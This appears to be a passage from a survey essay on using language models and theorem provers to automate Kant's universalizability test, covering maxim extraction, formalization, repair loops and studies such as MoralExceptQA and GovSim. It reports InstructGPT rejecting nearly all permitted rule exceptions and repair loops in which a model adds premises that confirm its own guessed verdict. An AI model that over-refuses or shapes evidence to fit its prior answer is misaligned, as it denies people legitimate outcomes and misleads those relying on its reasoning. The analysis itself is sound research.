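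Sanwoolu finds Herman's rules appealing, partly because a machine might learn them, but thinks that Kant's texts do not support Herman's claim that the rules rest on the moral law. Sanwoolu turns instead to practical judgment, the ability to recognize that a particular case falls under a general rule. The philosopher Vaccarino Bremner adds that the details of a case can also lead a person to revise the rule. In Sanwoolu's illustration, someone has promised to give Toby $5,000 and begins with the maxim of always keeping promises. The person then considers that the promise was made under duress, revises the maxim to allow breaking such promises, and tests the new version.

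According to Sanwoolu, AI systems have no practical judgment but have a functional equivalent. Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, use self-attention, which weighs the words of a text in relation to one another. This lets a model recognize that "lies" is a noun in "Speak no lies" and a verb in "He lies down". Sanwoolu compares this with human judgment, since both place a particular item in the right general category, and suggests that the same capacity could help a model form and test maxims.

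Sanwoolu also tried this out on Google's Gemini in 2024, with a single sentence: "Harry baked bread in an inefficient oven." Gemini first suggested the maxim of using an inefficient oven to bake bread even though it wastes energy, and said that it could not be universalized. When Sanwoolu asked for other possibilities, Gemini gave three:

- Harry uses whatever appliances are available, regardless of efficiency. Gemini said that this likely fails.
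- Harry uses the oven because he cannot afford a better one. Gemini said that this might pass or fail, depending on the framing and context.
- Harry uses the oven this once and will work towards a more sustainable solution. Gemini said that this is more likely to pass.

The sentence about Harry doesn't mention his income or his plans, so Gemini invented the circumstances behind the maxim about money. Sanwoolu takes this maxim as a sign of sensitivity to morally relevant facts. The invented circumstances would matter if they were true, and they can suggest questions to ask Harry, but they don't show what his maxim was.

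The argument's larger weakness is its step from context to moral relevance. A model needs context to understand the word "lies", but a model that understands every word of the student's account can still return the plain request. Self-attention works the same way whichever of the four maxims the model writes, so it is no evidence that the model will choose well. Sanwoolu concedes much of this, writing that Gemini's answers at best simulate sensitivity through statistical patterns, and holds that they support an equivalence only in "formal structure".

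A better argument for the same conclusion is that functional equivalence depends on what a system does, so the mechanism need not resemble human judgment. Language models learn from an enormous amount of writing in which people complain, apologize and make excuses. This writing contains a lot of information about which features people treat as important. A model might learn something like Herman's rules from it, although it would also learn to overlook whatever the writers habitually overlook.

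One conversation about an oven is very little evidence of whether a model has done so. A more informative test would change one detail at a time. The extracted maxim should change if the student instead tells her instructor the truth about her childcare, but not if the essay becomes a lab report. Sanwoolu reports no such comparison.

Sanwoolu proposes training systems by inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system would observe how a Kantian agent acts and infer the goals behind its behaviour. But the same behaviour can follow from different maxims. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper may charge everyone a fair price out of duty or because it is good for business. To train a system to tell these apart, somebody would have to label the examples with maxims, which means making the judgments that the system is supposed to learn.

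O'Neill's standard is also hard to apply when the agent is a machine. The student has an underlying intention that an extractor can identify correctly or incorrectly. Sanwoolu accepts that AI systems do not have a will in Kant's sense, so it is unclear what would make a particular maxim the true one behind a machine's action.

### Evidence from everyday text

Studies of related tasks give some idea of how well models do. *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used short exchanges, each made up of a prompt and a reply. Annotators had labelled each reply with up to three of six moral concerns (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and recorded whether they agreed with it, disagreed or were neutral. For example, a reply that recommends brushing one's teeth with laundry detergent is labelled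 "care" and "disagree".

Liu and colleagues asked the model deepseek-chat for these labels without any special training. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored as follows:

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Name the moral concern when there is one | 0.694 |
| Name the moral concerns when there are two | 0.274 |
| Name the moral concerns when there are three | 0.147 |
| Predict the annotators' judgment | 0.466 |

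Part of the fall may come from having more labels to get right. The fall is still a bad sign for maxim extraction, because difficult cases usually involve several concerns at once. The student's lie involves care for her child, fairness to her classmates and perhaps the authority of the department's rules. The test material was also relatively uncontroversial, since Liu and colleagues kept only the 26% of examples on which all annotators agreed.

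They then trained smaller models to work through the action, its consequences, the moral concerns and the attitude of the reply, and reported a substantial improvement. A procedure like this might suit harm-based universalization, but an extractor for Kant's test would also need to identify the agent's purpose, which these steps leave out.

*Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) deals more closely with purposes and reasons. Kumar and Jurgens asked people in six languages what they would do in a moral dilemma and why. For the detailed part of the study, they used 144 dilemmas modelled on those in psychological tests and 50 taken from Reddit. Participants rated how far each of eight factors, including emotions, relationships, responsibilities and laws, had contributed to their choice. The researchers then gave three small language models the dilemma, the participant's choice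 and some information about the participant, and asked them to name the factor the participant had rated highest.

The models did significantly better than chance. They scored lower than when predicting which of two actions a person chose, but they had eight factors to choose from, so this comparison means little. A more informative result is that they did worse on the Reddit dilemmas than on the constructed ones in every task, especially when they had to name the main factor or the ethical principle behind a choice. Kumar and Jurgens suggest that the constructed dilemmas contain explicit cues, while real ones are noisy and ambiguous. The maxims in Kant's literature differ from an ordinary message in a similar way.

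Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best systems of late 2026 can do. Neither study asked a model to write a maxim. Such a test would be difficult to score because a situation has no single correct maxim. Liu and colleagues decided not to train models to produce "rules of thumb", short statements of the norm that applies to a case, partly because several can fit the same situation. Scoring omissions might be easier. Readers could list what any acceptable maxim for a case must mention, such as the student's false statement, and count how often a model leaves it out.

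### Safeguards

A system could ask the language model for several candidate maxims and test all of them. If every candidate gets the same verdict, the choice of wording matters less. If the verdicts differ, the system can show the user which details change the result. For the student, it would report that the result depends on whether the maxim mentions the lie and on how many people share her circumstances. Taking the majority verdict would be a mistake, because a model can produce any number of narrow maxims that pass. The candidates may also all omit the same detail, since they come from the same model.

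A fixed template with separate places for the circumstances, the act and the purpose makes it obvious when a model omits one of them, but it does not check what the model writes in each place. Olson's act-for-purpose form has no place for circumstances, which blocks "when my name is John Doe" but also makes the marriage maxim harder to correct, because love would have to go into the description of the act or the purpose. Details can also get in through these descriptions, since FULL leaves them unchanged. For example, the purpose "has an extension in medieval history" would keep the course in the universal law. A ban on names and dates would not stop a model from writing "the only parent in a class of six".

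The agent could also confirm the maxim. This fits O'Neill's account well, because the agent is the obvious person to ask about an underlying intention. Showing the student a maxim and asking whether she agrees would invite her to choose the most flattering one. It is harder to give a self-serving answer to specific questions, such as whether she would have said that she was ill if she had overslept, or if the department gave extensions for childcare. She may still answer wrongly, even in good faith. Kant held in the *Groundwork* that even the most strenuous self-examination never fully uncovers a person's hidden motives. Asking the agent also cannot reveal a description of her act that she does not know applies, as in Oedipus's case.

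A program could look for tailoring by deleting each circumstance in turn and running the test again. If a maxim passes with a circumstance and fails without it, the program flags that circumstance. It would flag the essay's date, the student's role as a carer and John Doe's name. It would also flag love in the marriage example if the critics are right that the maxim fails without it. A person or a language model would still have to decide which flagged circumstances belong in the maxim.

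## Translating the maxim into logic and repairing failed proofs

After a language model has worded the student's maxim, it must translate the maxim into formulas that a prover can use. The notation alone can change the verdict on it, and many translation errors produce no error message.

### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose someone had encoded FULL in a prover and wanted to test the general lie, in which the student tries to get an extension by falsely saying she was ill. Autoformalization would go as follows.

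1. The model chooses predicates, which are properties and relations with places for individuals. It might use FalseIllness(x, y) for "x falsely tells y that x was ill" and Extension(x) for "x has an extension".
2. The model writes the formulas. The maxim becomes For(FalseIllness(student, instructor), Extension(student)). FULL's own procedure then produces the universal law, under which everyone who wills to have an extension falsely tells someone that they were ill. The model also has to write the background facts, for example that a claim of illness brings an extension only if the instructor believes it.
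3. The prover reads the formulas and, if they are all well formed, searches for a contradiction.
4. The system returns any error message or failed proof to the model, which revises the formulas or adds premises. The prover then tries again.

The repetition of the last two steps is the repair loop.

The prover does not interpret the names of predicates. If the model writes FalseIllness in the maxim and ClaimsIllness in the fact about belief, the prover treats them as unrelated until another formula states that every false claim of illness is a claim of illness. Olson's proof needed the same kind of formula to link false promises to promises. A translator can easily forget this link because it is obvious in English.

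An error message usually identifies the line and the problem, for instance that FalseIllness takes two arguments in the maxim but only one in the law. A failed proof is much less informative, because it may mean that a fact is missing, a formula is wrong, or the maxim really is permissible.

### The extension maxims in two notations

Olson's and Singh's notations treat the four maxims from the student's account differently:

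| Maxim | Olson: For(act, purpose) | Singh: (circumstances, act, goal) |
|---|---|---|
| General lie | For(student falsely claims illness to instructor, student has extension) | (student needs more time for coursework, ... falsely claims illness, student has extension) |
| Carer's lie | Same formula as the general lie | (childcare leaves student short of time and the rules make no allowance, ... falsely claims illness, student has extension) |
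| One-essay lie | Same formula as the general lie | (student needs more time for the 14 October essay, ... falsely claims illness, student has extension) |
| Plain request | For(student asks instructor for more time, student has extension) | (student needs more time for coursework, ... asks for more time, student has extension) |

The three lies differ only in their circumstances, which FULL does not represent, so they become one formula and get the same verdict. The universal law then covers everyone who wants an extension, so most claims of illness would be false. FULL stops the student from avoiding this result by limiting her maxim to carers, who are few in her class, but it also ignores the failed childcare, which many people would think relevant.

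Singh's notation keeps the three lies apart. What follows from this depends on a detail of the definitions, which give only the act a gap for a person. The circumstances and the goal are complete sentences about the student. Suppose everyone wills the carer's lie. Read literally, everyone then falsely claims to have been ill whenever *this student's* childcare fails, including classmates who have no children. Singh's convention of trust applies because everyone utters the falsehood, so nobody believes it and the lie fails. The one-essay lie fails in the same way. (This leaves aside the printed well-formedness condition, which would prohibit all four maxims anyway.)

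Hardly anyone means that when they ask what would happen if every carer did this. A translator could also put gaps in the circumstances and the goal, so that the law covers each person whose own childcare fails. This version matches the English, but it allows tailoring again. The law for the one-essay lie now covers only people who are short of time for that essay, just as John Doe's law covers only people called John Doe.

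The change also means that the convention of trust no longer applies, even to the general lie. Students who have enough time don't lie, so not everybody utters the falsehood, and the prover would need a new premise about how many false claims an instructor tolerates. Isabelle would accept either version of the triple without an error, so a person or another program would have to check which one the model had written.

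### Which failures a prover can detect

A translation can fail because a formula does not run, because it runs but means something other than the sentence, or because it is an accurate translation of a false premise. These failures need different checks:

| Failure | Example from the extension case | Can a prover detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The formula does not run | FalseIllness has two places in one line and one in another | Yes |
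| The formula runs but means something else | Everyone claims illness whenever this student's childcare fails | Only if the error causes a contradiction or another result that the system knows to be impossible |
| The formula is accurate but the premise is false | Instructors believe claims of illness only if nobody makes false ones | Only if the premise contradicts the others |

A reader can find a mistranslation by comparing the formula with the English sentence. This won't reveal a false premise, because a formula can accurately translate a false sentence. To check a premise about instructors, someone has to find out how they behave.

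Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, tried to reduce all three failures with Faithful-Refiner, a system that checks whether an explanation in ordinary language is enough to derive a conclusion from a premise. The language model first parses each sentence, so "The father and son kicked the ball" becomes a kicking event with two agents and a ball. The model then writes the formulas in Isabelle's language, and Isabelle's error messages go back to it for up to five rounds. The system also has Isabelle try to prove "False" from the premises, since a proof would show that they contradict each other.

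The system also checks quantifiers, words such as "all" and "some". The language model compares each formula with its world knowledge to avoid false axioms such as "all animals are mammals". Quantifier errors would also matter for the extension maxims. If the model writes that *some* instructor stops believing students when most claims are false, nothing follows about the student's own instructor, and the prover may find no contradiction.

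Quan and colleagues tested Faithful-Refiner on 300 explanations, 100 from each of three datasets about everyday scenes and school science. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, Isabelle verified 41, 17 and 7 explanations in the three datasets respectively on the first attempt, and 95, 90 and 73 after up to ten rounds of repair. An earlier system using the same model reached 69, 38 and 31.

The most useful result for Kant's test came from removing the quantifier check. This changed the number of verified explanations by between −7 and +4 out of 100 across two models and the three datasets, with increases in three of the six comparisons. But people who read samples of the formulas found that quantifier errors rose by 4 to 6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 6 to 10 for DeepSeek-V3. The number of successful proofs was therefore not a reliable measure of whether the formulas meant the same as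 the sentences.

Faithful-Refiner's evaluation also used fixed rules to turn the formulas back into English and measured how similar the result was to the original. The average similarity, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.79, 0.78 and 0.60 on the three datasets, compared with 0.67, 0.57 and 0.42 for the earlier system. Back-translation would help a person check the translation of the carer's lie, since "everyone claims illness when this student's childcare fails" is obviously wrong. An automatic similarity score might still be high, because that sentence uses nearly the same words as the correct one.

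### Discarding bad translations

*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often formulas run and how often they give the right answer. In one experiment, GPT-4o translated 230 multiple-choice logic puzzles from the US law school admission test into programs for a solver. Each puzzle has one correct answer.

| Rounds of repair allowed | Programs that ran | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
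| 0 | 87.8% | 36.1% |
| 1 | 96.5% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 97.4% | 45.7% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 36.5% |

After two rounds of repair, nearly every program ran, but more than half of the answers were still wrong. After a third round, accuracy fell by nine percentage points, or 21 puzzles. Damage from too much repair cannot explain most of the fall, because only about six of the 230 programs still failed to run after two rounds, and the third round could have altered only those. The main cause is probably that the model samples a new plan for each program and some plans are better than others.

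Ni and colleagues propose a method that uses this variation. The language model drafts 20 plans in ordinary language and writes a program from each. The system discards any program that allows no answer or more than one, then takes a majority vote among the rest. Discarding these programs raised GPT-4's accuracy on these puzzles from 45.1% to 78.4%. Without this step, increasing the number of plans from 10 to 20 added less than one percentage point.

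This works because an exam question has exactly one right answer, so a program that allows three answers must contain a mistake. The universal law test gives a weaker signal of mistakes. If a translation into Singh's logic proves that a maxim is both prohibited and permissible, the system can discard it. If a translation proves neither, it may still be accurate, because Singh's axiom doesn't imply that universalizable maxims are permissible. FULL gives no such signal, since it returns "permissible" whenever no contradiction follows. A vote also cannot correct an error that most translations share, such as a false belief about how instructors behave.

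Stronger language models gain less from the solver. Kimi-K2.5 answered 95.7% of the puzzles correctly by reasoning in words and 95.4% with *Draft-and-Prune*. Both scores are close to the highest the test can measure, because Ni and colleagues found nine faulty questions among the 230. For a model at this level, the main reason to use a solver is that a person can inspect the formulas and rerun the deduction.

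Legal and administrative rules are closer to ethics than logic puzzles are. *DeonticBench* contains 6,232 tasks on US federal taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. A model can answer directly or translate the rules and the case into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules. Translation helped on some of the harder tasks and hurt on others. OpenAI's o3 calculated 38% of baggage fees correctly when it answered directly and 91% when it wrote Prolog after seeing examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70 out of 100 when it decided directly whether claims about tax followed from the law, but at most 44 with Prolog. These results come from subsets of only 28 to 80 tasks each, selected for difficulty, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

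In the *DeonticBench* cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt, programming bugs caused at most 7% of the failures outside immigration appeals. In housing law, more than 90% of the failures came from applying the wrong rule. When the models had to calculate taxes without seeing examples, 52% of the failures came from applying the right rule to the wrong facts, such as the wrong filing status. A reader can detect these errors because the text of each case includes the relevant facts. A student's message about her essay contains no facts about what instructors would do if everyone lied to them, so a reader can't check a model's assumptions about this against the text.

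*DeonticBench* also shows how hard it is to verify a translation by its result. A language model wrote the benchmark's reference program for each task, and the researchers kept each program that ran and gave the known answer. They also had people check a sample. A program that reached the known answer for the wrong reason would still pass the automatic test. A new maxim has no known answer to compare with, so a system may end up using the language model's own verdict instead.

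### Logic-Explainer

The closest tested system for ethics, Logic-Explainer, does use the model's verdict in this way. *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) introduces the system, which was built to explain why an act is morally unacceptable. It combines GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old, with a solver for a variant of Prolog. It handles the statement "I crushed the frog" as follows.

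1. A separate program identifies the agent ("I"), the action ("crushed") and the thing acted on ("the frog").
2. GPT-3.5-turbo guesses which of six moral norms the act violates (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty). It also writes supporting facts, for example that crushing is compression, compression is a pushing force, and frogs are animals.
3. The model translates these facts into Prolog. The system adds rules that define the violations, such as the rule that physical harm to an animal violates care.
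4. The solver tries to prove each violation on the list and keeps the proof with the highest score.
5. If the solver's violation matches the model's guess, the system counts the explanation as valid, removes any facts that the proof did not use, and stops. Otherwise it asks the model for missing facts and a new guess, and runs the solver again.

Logic-Explainer already has a rule that cheating violates fairness, so for the student's lie it would only need to classify the lie as cheating. Kant's test is supposed to work without such a rule. Logic-Explainer does not universalize anything, since it represents neither an action's purpose nor a world where everyone acts the same way.

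The solver is also more permissive than Isabelle. It treats two predicates as the same if the numerical representations of their meanings are similar enough. In the frog example, the model's facts don't include a statement that crushing is harmful, but the solver connects "pushing force" to "physical harm" because their similarity score is 0.82. By the same reasoning, nudging a cow through a gate would violate the norm of care, since it involves a pushing force and a cow is an animal. This tolerance saves many proofs that would fail over a difference in wording, but it would be dangerous in Kant's test, where the verdict can depend on the difference between a promise and a false promise.

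The translation prompt, which shows GPT-3.5-turbo how to write Prolog, also contains an error. A worked example turns "Crush is compression" into a rule that all compression is crushing. This reverses the implication, but Prolog accepts the rule.

Quan and colleagues tested Logic-Explainer on 166 easy and 145 hard statements from ETHICS, a dataset of everyday moral judgments. Three annotators had labelled the norms each statement violates. They compared Logic-Explainer with chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, without a solver to guide it. The scores for naming the right norm weight all six norms equally, and the maximum is 100.

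| Method | Valid explanations, easy | Valid explanations, hard | Right norm, easy | Right norm, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 22.9% | 10.3% | 54.5 | 54.1 |
| Logic-Explainer before repair | 40.4% | 31.7% | 52.8 | 58.3 |
| Logic-Explainer after three rounds | 65.1% | 55.2% | 57.6 | 58.6 |
| Humans | – | – | 85.1 | 83.4 |

Three rounds of repair made the system much better at finding proofs for its answers but hardly improved the answers. On the hard statements, valid explanations rose by 23.5 percentage points, while the score for naming the right norm rose by only 0.3. On the easy statements, the gains were 24.7 and 4.8.

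### How repair favours the verdict already chosen

In these results, an explanation counts as "valid" if the solver proves the violation that the language model guessed, even if the human annotators disagree with the guess.

The repair prompt makes such matches more likely because it instructs the model to "Find any missing facts that will entail the provided hypothesis", where the hypothesis is the model's own guess. The model doesn't have to find the facts most relevant to the case, or any that count against its guess.

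One published example uses the statement "I left from the prison without checking out". GPT-3.5-turbo guessed that this violated authority, and gave as supporting facts that a prison is an institution of authority and that checking out keeps people safe. The solver couldn't prove the violation until the model added, in the next round, that leaving without permission breaks prison rules and is a form of disobedience. But the speaker could have been a prisoner, a visitor or a plumber. A prisoner who did this would have escaped, while a plumber may only have forgotten to sign a form. The added premises made the proof succeed without establishing who the speaker was.

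After adding facts, the model makes a new guess about the violation, and the solver can prove a different violation from the list. However, the model bases this guess on an explanation that now includes facts written to support the old guess.

Quan and colleagues also ran the loop with the human annotators' label in place of the model's guess, to build a collection of verified explanations. The solver verified 247 of the 311 statements within four rounds, and the researchers completed the other 64 by hand, so the loop can usually find a proof for a correct label. They report no run with deliberately incorrect labels for comparison. If the loop also verified most of those, a successful proof would be almost no evidence for the verdict.

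A repair loop around FULL would have the same bias. Suppose the language model predicts that the student's plain request is impermissible. With ordinary facts, the prover finds no contradiction, so the system prompts the model for missing facts that would produce one. The model might supply the premise that asking for an extension works only if somebody who wants one does not ask, which sounds like a remark about overworked instructors. Under the universal law, everyone who wants an extension asks for one, so asking no longer works, and FULL prohibits the request. The new premise is consistent with the others, and it passes the test of removing the universal law because the contradiction then disappears.

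If the model's initial guess is instead that the general lie is permissible, the prover can confirm it on the first attempt from a list of facts that omits trust. The system would then stop without making any repairs. In both cases every deduction is correct, and the final verdict is the same as the model's initial guess.

Several changes to the loop would reduce this bias:

- The system could ask for facts about extensions and trust before anyone mentions a verdict, preferably from a model that has not seen the maxim.
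- It could accept repairs to the syntax automatically but hold back any new premise until a person has approved it.
- It could run the loop once with the aim of proving the maxim impermissible and once with the aim of blocking that proof. If both succeed, the user can compare the added premises and see what the verdict depends on.

The last change would be especially useful for the plain request, because it would show the user the odd premise about other students not asking. None of these changes would establish which premises are true.

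### Choosing a logic and keeping moral premises out

Singh and Olson each chose a logic by hand, and the choice also affects how well a language model can translate. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* compares first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", with three deontic logics, which have special symbols for obligation and permission. In the deontic logic KD, for instance, "you are permitted to submit the assignment" follows from "you are obliged to submit it", whereas in first-order logic someone must add this rule as an axiom.

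The experiment used 103 cases, 47 of them about bioethics. The other 56 tested classical logic, common sense, default assumptions and the relations between obligation and permission. Each case consisted of premises, a conclusion and an explanation. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model translated the cases into Isabelle's language and had up to three rounds to repair the explanation. The table gives the results for first-order logic, KD and the Carmo–Jones logic, which is the logic of obligation that Singh's system builds on.

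| Logic | Verified, GPT-4o | Verified, DeepSeek | Syntax errors, GPT-4o | Syntax errors, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 39.8% | 42.7% | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| KD | 77.7% | 76.7% | 1.9% | 7.8% |
| Carmo–Jones logic | 74.8% | 61.2% | 5.8% | 19.4% |

Judging by these numbers, a language model could often write usable formulas in Singh's base logic, though with more syntax errors than in simpler logics. First-order logic did best on the common-sense cases, which resemble the background facts that a universal law test needs. A hybrid might therefore work well if it stated facts about instructors and trust without deontic symbols and used the logic of obligation only for the verdict.

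Each case came with its moral conclusion, and the system looked for an explanation that would prove it, so the success rates do not measure whether the conclusions are right. The paper states that it studies what explains a decision "whatever the decision is".

In one case, a patient severely confused by a fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The premises are that one should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good, and the given conclusion is that one ought to treat the patient. The first proof in the Carmo–Jones logic failed. GPT-4o repaired it by adding that when a refusal is not autonomous, the obligation to promote wellbeing by providing life-saving treatment takes precedence. Isabelle could then derive the conclusion. The added sentence may well be right, but it is a moral principle that resolves the conflict between autonomy and wellbeing in this case.

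Such a principle can be a legitimate part of an explanation in bioethics, but it would defeat the purpose of a universalizability test, where the background facts are supposed to be non-moral. A model that had to prove that the student's lie is impermissible could add the premise that one ought never to deceive an instructor. The prover would then derive the verdict without using any facts about what happens when everyone lies.

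A deontic logic makes this shortcut fairly easy to detect, because a program can search the background facts for the symbols that mean "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden" and reject any fact that contains one. The model could still put a moral judgment into an ordinary predicate, for example by writing that instructors grant extensions only to students who make "acceptable" requests. The prover treats "acceptable" like any other predicate, so a reader has to notice that it expresses a moral judgment.

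## Asking the language model to judge universalizability itself

Translation errors disappear if nobody translates anything. In the simplest design, a person describes a situation in ordinary language, and a prompt instructs a language model to carry out the whole test:

1. State the maxim.
2. Describe the universalized world.
3. Decide whether the act would still achieve its purpose in that world. A prompt for harm-based universalization would ask instead whether things would go badly.
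4. Give a verdict.

### The case for leaving out the prover

This design accepts any situation a person can describe, and nobody has to choose predicates or a logic. It also handles words such as "few" and "most", which FULL lacks. For example, a language model can reason that an instructor will probably keep trusting students if few claims of illness are false, but will stop if most are.

Language models also handle exceptions more easily. Unlike FULL, a language model that has rejected Karli's false promise can revise its verdict when told that Jan is holding her car as security. It can also prompt the user for a missing fact, such as whether the student would have lied after oversleeping.

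Strong models may not lose much accuracy by reasoning in words, since Kimi-K2.5 solved the law school puzzles as well without a solver as with one. But those puzzles include every relevant fact, so they are much easier than a question about what instructors would do.

Because the same model chooses the maxim, supplies the facts and draws the conclusion, it can fit all three to a first impression, and the design has no check that would detect this. For example, if the student's excuse seems reasonable, the model can choose a maxim that permits only carers to lie, assume that few students have children, and conclude that the maxim is universalizable.

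The test a model applies also depends on how the prompt is worded. Olson points out that asking whether you would want others to act as you do, for example, is closer to the Golden Rule. A model may switch tests even when the prompt uses Kant's terms. Gemini may have done so when it rejected the maxim about Harry's inefficient oven. If everyone baked this way, everyone would still have bread, so the maxim appears to pass the practical contradiction test. The wasted energy is a reason to reject it under the harm-based test.

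### Predicting when people allow exceptions

By 2022, researchers were guiding language models through moral questions step by step, although not with Kant's test. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) examines when people think it is acceptable to break a rule. Its dataset, MoralExceptQA, contains 148 short scenarios about three rules: do not cut in line, do not interfere with other people's property, and do not cannonball into the pool at a summer camp. Jin and colleagues invented the third rule, so no model could have been trained on discussions of it.

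Participants in the United States judged each scenario. For instance, 88% would let a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar order without waiting, but only 5% would let someone whose flight leaves in three hours skip to the front. The model has to predict whether people tend to allow the exception.

Jin and colleagues compared two ways of getting a verdict from OpenAI's InstructGPT. One asks for it directly. The other, MoralCoT, first asks the model what the rule's purpose is, whether the act goes against that purpose, and who would gain or lose, adding each answer to the next prompt. It then asks whether, given all this, the person may break the rule.

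The table gives weighted F1 scores, which reward a model for recognizing both the permitted exceptions and the forbidden ones. The maximum is 100.

| Rule | Scenarios | Random guessing | Always "no" | InstructGPT asked directly | MoralCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting in line | 66 | 44.9 | 33.3 | 42.4 | 62.1 |
| Property | 54 | 57.6 | 70.6 | 70.0 | 70.7 |
| Cannonballing | 28 | 48.4 | 33.3 | 50.5 | 54.0 |
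| All | 148 | 49.4 | 46.0 | 53.9 | 64.5 |

MoralCoT also beat Delphi++, an extended version of Delphi that scored 58.3 overall. But nearly all of MoralCoT's improvement over InstructGPT came from the queue cases. On the property cases, it did no better than a program that always answers "no", and on the invented rule it was only a little better than guessing.

The gain also looks smaller when measured by accuracy. MoralCoT got 66.1% of answers right, compared with 64.4% for the direct question and 60.8% for always answering "no". MoralCoT's questions mainly changed which mistakes the model made. Asked directly, InstructGPT almost never allowed an exception, and 99% of its errors were refusals that people disagreed with. With MoralCoT, this share fell to 67%.

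These scores are out of date, since InstructGPT is many generations old and GPT-4 later did better. Even with a newer model, the task would not test universalization. MoralCoT's questions draw on contractualism, which bases moral decisions on what the people affected could agree to, and none of them concerns what would happen if everyone did the same.

Human judgments can also differ from the result of Kant's test. In one scenario, a stranger offers to pay Hank $100 to break all the windows in his neighbour's house, and only 3% of participants found this acceptable. If everyone with such an offer took it, Hank would still get his $100. His maxim seems to pass the practical contradiction test, unless we give him a further purpose such as keeping his own windows. A model that correctly predicts the participants' judgments here gives the wrong answer for this version of Kant's test.

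### Telling agents what happens if everyone overfishes

A later experiment does put "everyone" into the prompt. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a resource. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, learn what the others caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish population collapses. A run lasts at most twelve months. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics.

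Without added guidance, most of the models emptied the resource almost at once. GPT-4o did best, sustaining it for the full year in 53% of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47% and GPT-4-turbo with 40%. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the others failed because they could not simulate the long-term effects of greedy choices on the group.

Piatti and colleagues therefore added a statement to each agent's memory that "if everyone takes more than f(t), the shared resources will decrease next month". The prompt gives f(t) as a number. When the lake is full at 100 tons, the group can catch 50 because the remaining 50 will double, so each agent's share is 10. If each agent takes 11 tons, 45 remain and the lake recovers only to 90. They call the added statement "universalization", after the question "What if everybody does that?", which earlier psychological work found to influence people's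 judgments about shared resources.

The statement increased average survival by 4 months and each agent's total catch by 29 units, which is 24% of the maximum. (These averages leave out Claude 3 Opus, which was too expensive to test again, and two cases that had already reached twelve months.)

But the experimenters had already done the universalizing. They imagined everyone taking more, worked out the consequence from the growth rate, and gave the agents the resulting limit. The agents only had to keep to that limit, without stating a maxim, imagining a world where everyone acted on it, or looking for a contradiction.

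*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing experiment with three runs per condition and some newer models. The table shows some of its results. One agent can sustainably catch at most 120 tons in a year.

| Model | Months survived without the statement | Months survived with it | Tons per agent without it | Tons per agent with it |
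|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 32.7 | 20.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 6.7 | 27.3 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 23.0 | 66.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 29.3 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 120.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 71.3 | 115.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 119.4 | 120.0 |

The effect is large and it replicates. GPT-4o already preserved the lake without the statement, but caught much less than it safely could. With the statement, its catch rose by more than half. This hints that the statement works by telling the model the exact limit, since a moral reminder to think of everyone else would hardly make an already cautious model take more fish.

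Two other replications varied the prompt. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tested recent small open models and confirmed that the statement helps, but concluded that the improvement comes mainly from the numerical instruction rather than the principle of universalization. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, tried universalization prompts at several levels of abstraction. Older models benefited a lot from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied.

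This fits another result from Piatti and colleagues. They separately asked each model to calculate the sustainable limit, assuming everyone catches the same amount. Differences in accuracy on this task accounted for 76% of the variation in survival time between models. The correlation doesn't prove that the calculation was the obstacle, since better models are better at many things, but one would expect such a correlation if it was.

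Another of Curvo and colleagues' experiments, which mixed different models and did not use the added statement, gives better evidence of universalizing. In a published conversation, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini had caught 20 tons. A DeepSeek-V3 agent pointed out that the lake could not recover if they all increased their catches and proposed a limit of 10 tons each, and the first agent agreed. The DeepSeek-V3 agent had considered the effect of everyone overfishing and worked out the limit without help. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived all twelve months in every run. Groups of three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents did so in only one run in three.

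### Prudence and Kantian equilibrium

Even this conversation does not show that the model would reject a maxim for failing Kant's test. Piatti and colleagues note that a purely selfish fisherman who thinks ahead also has to preserve the lake. The simulation therefore cannot distinguish this kind of prudence from universalizing.

It cannot distinguish the two universalization tests either. Suppose an agent takes 20 tons to increase its income over the year. If everyone does this, the lake is empty after one month, so the act defeats its purpose and does harm. If the agent only wants income this month, it still gets its 20 tons when everyone does the same, so the maxim passes the practical contradiction test and fails only the harm-based one.

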